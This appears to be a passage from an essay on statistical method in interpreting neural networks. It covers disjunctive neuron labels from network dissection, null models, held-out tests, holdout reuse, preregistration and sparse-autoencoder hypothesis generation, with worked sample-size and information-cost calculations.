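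In ResNet18, the two lowest activation ranges often received labels such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey" or "Black OR Blue OR Sky". The same few labels kept appearing for different neurons, which suggested that they had little to do with what each neuron had learned, although they could be read as showing that weak activity represents colour. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every range received labels of this kind. They concluded that these were default labels, which the search returns when activations are random.

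The table shows how often the ranges received default labels in 128 randomly chosen neurons of each network, and the average IoU of the formulas for ResNet18.

| Range of activations | Average IoU, ResNet18 | Default labels, ResNet18 | Default labels, DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
| Middle | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
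| Highest | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

The labels with the highest IoU were therefore mostly ones that an untrained network would also have received, so an interpreter who ranked descriptions by score would have put the least informative at the top. In both networks, default labels go with activations close to zero. These activations fall in the lowest range in ResNet18, because its layer turns negative activations into zeros, and in the middle range in DenseNet161, because its layer also has negative activations.

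This null model rules out the interpretation that the colour labels show what the neuron learned in training. La Rosa and colleagues chose five ranges because using more ranges mostly repeated the same labels.

They warn that making formulas longer can artificially raise IoU, and they recommend using several measures together. One of these, label masking, hides everything in a picture except the parts that the formula covers, then checks how similar the neuron's activity stays. For the strongest activations, three-term formulas had a higher average IoU than single concepts (0.08 compared with 0.05) but a lower label-masking score (0.57 compared with 0.62). Both label-masking scores varied a lot from neuron to neuron, so this is weak evidence that longer formulas are worse, but it doesn't support the idea that they are better.

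La Rosa and colleagues also made the search much faster. Their method scored 129 formulas per neuron on average, compared with about 40,000 for the original, because it estimates the best score each formula could reach and skips those that cannot score highest. A correction for the number of formulas searched should still count the skipped ones, because any of them could have scored highest if the activations had been different.

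### Neurons that respond to several things

A defender of disjunctive categories can reply that some neurons, called polysemantic, do respond to unrelated things. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons with their formulas and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. La Rosa and colleagues, who looked at all five activation ranges, put the figure at about 85%, though they caution that such judgements are subjective. One of their neurons responded at different strengths to windmills, closets and amusement parks.

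Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and reports the suggestion that a network may pack concepts more efficiently if they share neurons. This is a reason to expect neurons that respond to unrelated things. Under that hypothesis, "cats or cars" accurately describes the neuron's activity, and an interpreter who insisted on "cats" alone would miss its response to cars.

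Other disjunctions look odd only because the program has no word for what their terms share. Mu and Andreas judged that 88 of the 128 neurons had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, and in 28 of these the words in the formula had no obvious connection. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, which the neuron seemed to detect, but nobody had labelled vertical rails in the pictures, so the formula described a simple category clumsily, by listing objects that have them.

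Network dissection picks the best label from a fixed list. Räz sees a general weakness in this, because the best explanation on a limited list may still be false. People could inspect the pictures instead, but the same region of a picture can have several meanings. The network might detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see an aeroplane.

Even if a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its activity may not mean "cat or car". In an invented code, 101 stands for "heron" and 110 for "ladder". The first digit is 1 in both, but people who use the code read all three digits together, so the first digit doesn't mean "heron or ladder" to them. Likewise, if later layers combine the cat-and-car neuron with others to tell cats from cars, the meanings belong to patterns across several neurons.

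### Telling a real disjunction from a fitted one

An odd formula may list things the neuron really responds to, stand in for a category that has no name, or be a chance match found by the search. IoU measured on the pictures used for the search cannot distinguish these cases.

Testing on new pictures exposes many of the terms that raised the score by chance. In the invented example, 20 of the second concept's 100 patches fell inside the mask. If only 18 fall inside in new pictures that are otherwise the same, adding the concept lowers the IoU from 0.231 to 48/212, or 0.226. An interpreter could keep only the terms that still raise the score on new pictures.

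A charge for length makes each new term pay for itself. Picking one term from 1,000 concepts takes log₂ 1,000 bits of information, or about 10, and the choice between OR, AND and AND NOT takes 1.6 more. In return, a better formula makes it cheaper to record where the neuron is active. If k of the n patches in a group are active, recording which ones takes about n × H(k/n) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

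Suppose the pictures in the invented example contain 20,000 patches. The formula divides them into patches it covers and patches it does not, and the total cost is the sum of the two groups' costs. The table adds a third concept that has only three patches, one of them inside the mask, and does not overlap the first concept.

| Formula | IoU | Bits to record the neuron's activity | Bits saved by the extra term |
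|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | 0.231 | 732 | |
| First OR second concept | 0.238 | 647 | 85 |
| First OR third concept | 0.235 | 726 | 5 |

Both extra terms raise the IoU by a similar amount, but only the second concept saves more bits than it takes to describe. Counting the bits needed for the description works much like a Bonferroni correction. With a code fixed in advance, the probability of saving s bits or more by luck is at most 2^(−s). An interpreter searching through 1,000 terms should therefore require a saving of about 14 bits to keep the chance that any of them passes by luck below 5%.

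These figures are valid only if the patches are independent. If the second concept's 20 active patches all came from one photograph, the 85-bit saving would be a case of pseudoreplication.

A penalty for length also depends on the vocabulary. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" takes about 30 bits for its terms, while "vertical rails" would take about 10 if it were in the vocabulary. The longer description would then be penalised only because the people who labelled the pictures had not thought of rails. Lewis addressed the same problem in scientific theories by proposing to measure simplicity only in words for perfectly natural properties. Nobody has a list of those for a picture network, so a length penalty is more useful for comparing formulas in one vocabulary than for deciding whether a neuron's category is simple.

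The number of neurons matters as well as the number of words. Landau and Keren discuss a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activations and the properties of its inputs grows with the model's size. When they controlled for this, much of the similarity that others had reported between the internal states of different models disappeared. Their paper was about similarity between models, but an interpreter who searches a network for a neuron that matches "heron or teapot" also has more chances of finding a spurious match when the network is larger.

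Changing the inputs can test each part of a disjunction separately. For "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", the interpreter would paste each object into pictures that contain none of the three and check whether it activates the neuron more than another object of the same size does. If only cradles have an effect, the other two terms do not belong in the description. Pasting in a garden fence would test the guess that the neuron responds to vertical rails. If the neuron responds to the fence, the single category predicts something that the list of three does not. Label masking cannot replace this test, because it keeps everything the formula covers, so the neuron's response could come from only one of the terms.

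Mu and Andreas similarly used the formulas to change a network's answers. They chose words and image patches to insert that would activate particular neurons, and report that the network's predictions changed in predictable ways. This is stronger evidence than a high IoU, although a successful insertion supports only the term it used. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, masked neurons' activations in one range and counted how many predictions changed, which shows whether the network uses that range, regardless of its label.

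An interpreter can test whether a true disjunction, such as "cat or car", is also a meaning by looking at how the rest of the network treats cats and cars. He or she could swap the neuron's activations for a picture of a cat and a picture of a car while leaving every other neuron alone. If the two values are nearly equal, the swap will change little, and the interpreter needs to know what the later layers do with the other neurons. If those layers react in the same way to cats and cars wherever this neuron matters, there is a case for saying that it stands for one category containing both. If they use the other neurons to process cats and cars differently, the disjunction describes when the neuron is active but not what the network uses its activity to represent.

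## What held-out prediction and preregistered categories can settle

An interpreter who notices in a table that one symbol goes with "things that go up" has no reliable way to correct for the search that led to that category. But the interpreter can still make a held-out prediction by fixing the category's definition and then testing it on trials that played no part in suggesting it. The length of the search then doesn't matter, because the new results could not have influenced the choice of category. What a successful prediction shows depends on how the new trials differ from the old ones.

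### Three ways for test data to be new

The interpreter can rerun the old inputs, run new inputs of the old kinds, or run inputs of new kinds. Four invented systems illustrate the difference. Each returns the symbol A or B for a picture. The interpreter shows each system one picture from each of ten kinds, lists the kinds that gave A, and gives the list a general name that could apply to other kinds, such as "animal" or "thing that goes up". The table shows the average agreement score to expect afterwards.

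| How the system chooses its symbol | List, old pictures again | List, new pictures of the old kinds | General name, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin on every run | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin once for each picture | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin once for each kind | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Returns A for animals and B for everything else | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Running the old pictures again catches only the first system, where the match was luck on each run. Many AI systems always return the same output for the same input, so they always pass this test. New pictures of the old kinds also catch the second system, whose symbols belong to single pictures rather than kinds. The third system passes both tests. Its list is correct for all ten kinds, but a general name such as "thing that goes up" will do no better than chance on an eleventh.

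The table has no column for testing the list on new kinds because the list makes no prediction about them. Suppose A went with herons, frogs, ladders and kites, and B with the other six kinds. A kettle is in neither group. The interpreter could add that everything else gives B, but someone else could add that everything else gives A. Both rules fit the original results perfectly but make opposite predictions for every new kind. If one of them succeeds, its success is due to the added rule, not the list.

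The first half of "animals or teapots" predicts that snakes will produce *vokt* strings, while the second half only repeats what the interpreter has already seen. Testing kettles and umbrellas would show whether the teapots belong to a more general category. Umbrellas are the newer kind of input, since a kettle is so much like a teapot that success with kettles would be little evidence about umbrellas. An interpreter can also test new messages instead of new inputs, as Lipinski and colleagues did when they composed messages from the parts in their dictionary.

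### A protocol for a single test

The order of the steps matters more than any of the statistics.

1. Explore one set of trials freely. Try different partitions, clustering algorithms and scores, and look at the results as often as you like.
2. Freeze the analysis. Write down the input partition, the rule for assigning a new output to a cluster, the score, the number of trials, the null model and the result that will count as a success.
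3. Collect fresh inputs, and sort them into the categories before running the system on them.
4. Run the test once and report the result, whatever it is.

The partition has to be a rule that another person could apply. If the fresh pictures include a toy horse, somebody must decide whether it is an animal before anyone knows its string. The rule for assigning strings to clusters must also be fixed in advance, because rerunning the clustering algorithm on the new strings could move the boundary. For the *vokt* and *serul* strings, the rule might be to compare each new string with ten typical members of each cluster, and to count a string as an error if it is equally close to both. This tests the link between strings and categories, but not whether the clusters differ, which splitting the sample does not settle.

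### How many inputs the test needs

Suppose the interpreter expects an agreement score of 70% and wants to tell it from 50%. The test should have a false-positive rate of at most 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the match if it is real (its power). If p₀ is the chance rate and p₁ the expected rate, the approximate number of independent inputs is

n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

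The two constants come from the bell curve, where a value falls more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean 5% of the time and more than 0.842 above it 20% of the time. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives (0.823 + 0.386) / 0.2 = 6.04, and squaring this gives 36.5, so the interpreter needs 37 inputs. An exact calculation agrees, since a coin would match at least 24 of the 37 about 4.9% of the time and a system with a true rate of 70% would do so 81% of the time. Such a system would fail about one test in five, so a single failure does not prove that a match was false.

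The number rises quickly as the difference gets smaller.

| Rate to rule out | Expected rate | Independent inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 37 |
| 50% | 60% | 153 |
| 70% | 72.5% | About 2,000 |

The second row applies to the teapots in the first invented example. Twelve of the twenty, or 60%, produced *vokt* strings, and it would take about 153 teapot pictures to reliably distinguish that rate from an even split. The third row applies if a randomised version of the system scores 70%, as imagined earlier. A score of 72.5% is easy to distinguish from chance, but distinguishing it from that null model's score would take about 2,000 pictures, even if the 70% is treated as exact.

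These counts assume independent inputs, so testing a claim about animals in general requires pictures of 37 new kinds, not 37 pictures of pandas and staplers.

### Categories that coincide in the test data

A held-out test cannot separate two categories that give the same predictions for the test inputs. The interpreter should therefore write down rivals such as "thing with a rounded body" when freezing the analysis, and include inputs that they classify differently from "animal", such as stick insects and kettles. If "animal" scores 70% on these pictures, the rival scores 30%, and the same 37 pictures are enough to choose between them. This method covers only rivals that somebody has thought of, and Goodman's riddle shows that there are always others.

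### When a test set stops being fresh

Researchers seldom follow the last step of the protocol. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that analysts rarely use a holdout set (data kept aside for testing) only once. Analysts adjust something after seeing the result, then test again on the same data.

The team demonstrated the danger with random data. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random numerical attributes, and gave each point one of two labels at random. Half of the points served as training data and the other half as the holdout set. A simulated analyst compared each attribute's correlation with the label in the two halves, and kept only attributes whose correlations had the same sign in both and were at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then had 500 of these attributes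 vote on the label, and measured the accuracy of the vote on the same holdout half.

The reported accuracy was over 63%, although no method can predict random labels more than half the time. A rough calculation accounts for the extra 13 points. About 5% of the 10,000 attributes, or 500, pass both checks by luck. Their average correlation with the label in the holdout half is about 0.015, which is too weak for any one attribute to be useful as a predictor. But adding up all 500 shifts the total towards the right label by about 7.6, against a random spread of about 22 (the square root of 500), which is enough to be right 63% of the time.

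An interpreter makes the same mistake by using the test pictures to decide whether teapots belong in the category, then reporting the category's agreement score on those pictures.

Dwork and colleagues also show how to limit the damage by counting what an analyst has learned from the holdout set. An analyst who has learned k yes-or-no answers could have seen any of up to 2ᵏ sets of answers, and each set might have led to a different next test. If each of those tests would have a false-positive rate of a, the chance that the next test gives a false positive is at most 2ᵏ × a. After five yes-or-no answers, the interpreter would need a significance level of 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, to keep the sixth test's false-positive rate to at most 5%. Exact scores reveal more than "pass" or "fail", so they require an even stricter level.

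The team designed a program called Thresholdout to control access to a holdout set that analysts have to reuse. When the analyst asks for a score, the program calculates it on both the training data and the holdout set. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the holdout score is close to it. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. In the simulation with random labels, this prevented the false accuracy. When 20 of the attributes did correlate with the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. These simulations used settings outside the range that the mathematical proof covers, so they are evidence that the method works in practice but do not demonstrate the guarantee.

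Thresholdout can answer an enormous number of questions, but it can handle only a limited number of hypotheses that fit the training data and fail on the holdout set. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that this limit grows only with the square of the size of the holdout set. It describes scientists forming their hypotheses on exploration data and using the guarded data to confirm them before publication. Someone interpreting an AI system can usually do something simpler and run the system on new inputs.

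### Related trials on both sides of a split

Even a test set that nobody has looked at may not be independent of the exploration data. In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to find coloured cylinders in simulated buildings. The navigator moves through the building and is given the target colour, but its only view is from its camera. The oracle has a map showing the cylinders and the navigator's position, but is not told which cylinder is the target. The agents exchange messages at every step.

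In one version, each message gives weights to two words. The weights add up to 1, so a single number describes the message. The team saw that most of these numbers were close to 0 or 1, so they divided them into three symbols with cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.8. The navigator's first message was one symbol when the target was red, white or black, and another for the other five colours. A classifier that predicted the symbol from the colour was almost 100% accurate on held-out data.

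The team recorded every step of 1,000 episodes, each one complete search. They split the data by step rather than by episode, with a 3:1 ratio of training data to held-out test data. The target stays the same throughout a search for one cylinder, so steps with the same target in the same building could appear in both sets.

This probably made little difference to the result for colours. The classifier received only the colour, which has eight possible values, so it could not recognise an episode and could learn only a table with eight rows. The split matters more for the oracle's reply, which depended on where the target was. A second classifier predicted the symbol in that reply from the target's position relative to the navigator, with about 89% accuracy. At each step, the navigator moves 25 centimetres or turns 30 degrees, so many test positions are next to training positions from the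 same episode. The classifier could have got some of them right by repeating the answers for neighbouring positions. Dividing the data by episode, or preferably by building, would show how much of the 89% remains.

"Red, white or black" lists three colours without naming a property they share, and the test data contained the same eight colours as the training data. New colours can't be tested without changing the system, because the navigator receives the target as one of eight codes. A list can completely describe the behaviour of such a system. Agents with three words instead of two grouped red with green, pink and cyan, so the colours themselves don't seem to require the original grouping.

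Other results suggest that the oracle uses this odd category. In searches for two cylinders, the navigator's message identifies the current target only if the two colours belong to different groups. If the oracle relies on the message, its symbol should follow the current target's position more closely in those searches. Patel and colleagues found that a classifier could predict the symbol from that position with 84% accuracy when the colours belonged to different groups, and with 76% accuracy when they did not. The list, which the team drew up from the navigator's messages, therefore also helped to predict the oracle's behaviour. This is better evidence for a disjunctive category than predicting the messages in another quarter of the same steps.

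Accuracy on held-out messages does not show that the receiver uses them. When the target was in the navigator's view, replacing the oracle's messages with random ones did not change the navigator's overall performance.

### What preregistration adds

Fresh data protect one test from the search that came before it, but an interpreter can still run 20 such tests, each on its own fresh data, and report only the one that worked. Preregistration addresses this problem by having the interpreter deposit a dated, unalterable record of the frozen analysis before running the test. The record includes the preregistered categories, or a rule for forming them.

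Readers can then compare the plan with the published result. If the plan lists 20 partitions, they can divide the significance level by 20. If it specifies 37 trials and the paper reports 61, they can ask why the interpreter continued. Patel and colleagues did not preregister, but they usefully listed meanings they had looked for in the oracle's messages and not found, such as the best next move. However, readers cannot tell whether such a list is complete.

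Preregistration comes from fields where data are expensive to collect. A psychologist who wanted to cheat would have to recruit participants secretly before registering the plan. But an interpreter of an AI system could run a thousand trials in a few minutes, keep the category that fit best, and register it as if it were a guess made beforehand. One safeguard is to have another person choose the test inputs after the registration date. Another is to use a random number published after that date to select the inputs from a large collection.

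### Evidence from psychology

Evidence on whether preregistration works comes mainly from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 standard articles, using the first hypothesis in each. In a Registered Report, the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the results exist. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. A plausible explanation is that the format reduces false positives, selective publication, or both, though the two effects are hard to separate. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they are less sure of.

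Parapsychology can serve as a null model for psychology, because most scientists believe that the effects it studies do not exist. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared studies in a parapsychology registry with studies from the same period that were not preregistered. In the registered studies, 16% of results were significant, compared with 46.6% in the others. If psychic abilities do not exist, only about 5% should be significant, so preregistration seems to have removed many false positives but not all of them.

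Preregistration may do less when no journal has reviewed the plan in advance. In 193 ordinary preregistered psychology studies, an average of 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without preregistration. But the preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 compared with 116, and larger samples detect more of the real effects. Researchers were not randomly assigned to preregister in any of these comparisons, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

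The results may be mixed partly because researchers write vague plans or don't follow them. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) checked 300 studies and found that the plans often lacked details of the method and that undisclosed deviations were common. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (2025) looked at 100 preregistered meta-analyses. All of them departed from their plans, with a median of nine deviations, most of them undisclosed.

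An interpreter of an AI system can avoid much of this by registering a program instead of a description. A program that assigns the strings to clusters, computes the score and runs the null model leaves little room for interpretation. But a frozen plan may turn out to be a bad one. If ten of the 37 new strings resemble neither cluster, the interpreter has to count them as the plan requires, even if they are plainly a third kind of string. The interpreter can report the third kind as an exploratory finding, but needs fresh inputs to confirm it.

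### Registering a procedure in place of categories

A defender of alien content may object that people who preregister categories will choose human ones, such as "animal" or "tool", so no one will ever test a category that no language has a word for.

The protocol already resolves part of this objection, because it allows any category the interpreter finds during exploration, however odd. The objection applies only to an interpreter who registers the categories before looking at any data. Even then, the interpreter can register a procedure for finding categories instead of the categories themselves.

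Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe a procedure of this type, called HypotheSAEs. It starts with a collection of texts and something to predict about them, for example speeches in the US Congress and the speaker's party. It then takes three steps:

1. Turn each text into a list of numbers with an embedding model, and train a sparse autoencoder on these lists to find features.
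2. Select the features that best predict the party.
3. Have a language model read texts that activate each selected feature to different degrees and write a description, such as "criticizes tax breaks for the wealthy".

Nobody names a category beforehand. To test the descriptions, a second language model reads held-out texts, which played no part in these steps, and records which descriptions apply to each. The team then checks whether each description helps predict the party after accounting for all the others, so two descriptions of the same pattern will not usually both count.

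The team ran the procedure on congressional speeches, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and pairs of news headlines with click rates, producing 20 descriptions for each. The significance level was 0.0025 after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports that 45 of the 60 descriptions passed on the held-out texts, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. On average, 0.15 of the 60 would pass by chance alone. In a larger run on the speeches, 33 of 100 descriptions passed, and 28 of those still helped to predict the speaker's party after the team controlled for a list of partisan phrases from earlier research.

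So categories that nobody named in advance can survive a strict test on new data, although a quarter of them failed in the first runs and two thirds in the larger one. The texts and the facts to predict came from people, not from an opaque system. But the procedure only needs inputs and something to predict about them, so an interpreter could use it to predict the output cluster instead of the speaker's party. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for this kind of work, arguing that they can bring up unknown concepts for further study, whereas many other methods exist for acting on known ones.

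*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes a variation in which the autoencoder is trained beforehand on a separate collection of texts. The candidate categories then do not depend on the data under study, and the remaining task is to test many of them at once with a suitable correction for multiple comparisons.

A description can pass a statistical test and still be wrong. HypotheSAEs reported the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" as one of its best predictors of a Republican speaker, with p < 0.001, but the low p-value was not enough to show that the phrase would be a useful sign of partisan rhetoric. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes another system, ExperiGen, which rejected this hypothesis as spurious. ExperiGen tests its hypotheses with further experiments and revises them based on the results.

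A registered procedure also has human choices built into it. The embedding model learned from human writing, so it may discard a distinction that matters only to the system under study, and the language model can describe features only in human terms. Movva and colleagues prove a result that shows how much the second limitation can cost. Suppose the aim is to predict whether a picture will produce a *vokt* string. Let S(feature) be the difference between the share of *vokt* strings when the feature is active and the share when it is not, and let S(description) be the same difference for pictures that do and do not fit the description. Then

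S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − m) / q

Here m is either how often the feature is active when the description fits or how often the description fits when the feature is active, whichever is smaller. Likewise, q is either the share of pictures on which the feature is inactive or the share that the description does not fit, whichever is smaller.

In an invented example, *vokt* strings appear for 75% of pictures with the feature and 45% of the others, a difference of 0.30. If m is 0.9 and q is 0.95, δ is about 0.11, and the description must show a difference of at least 0.19. If the best available description has an m of only 0.6, δ is about 0.42, which is larger than 0.30, so the description is not guaranteed to show any difference.

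The interpreter should therefore test both the feature and its description on held-out pictures. If the feature predicts *vokt* strings and every description fails, the system may be using a category that people have no words for. A language model that writes poor descriptions would give the same result, so the interpreter should first check whether people who study examples of the feature can recognise it in new pictures.
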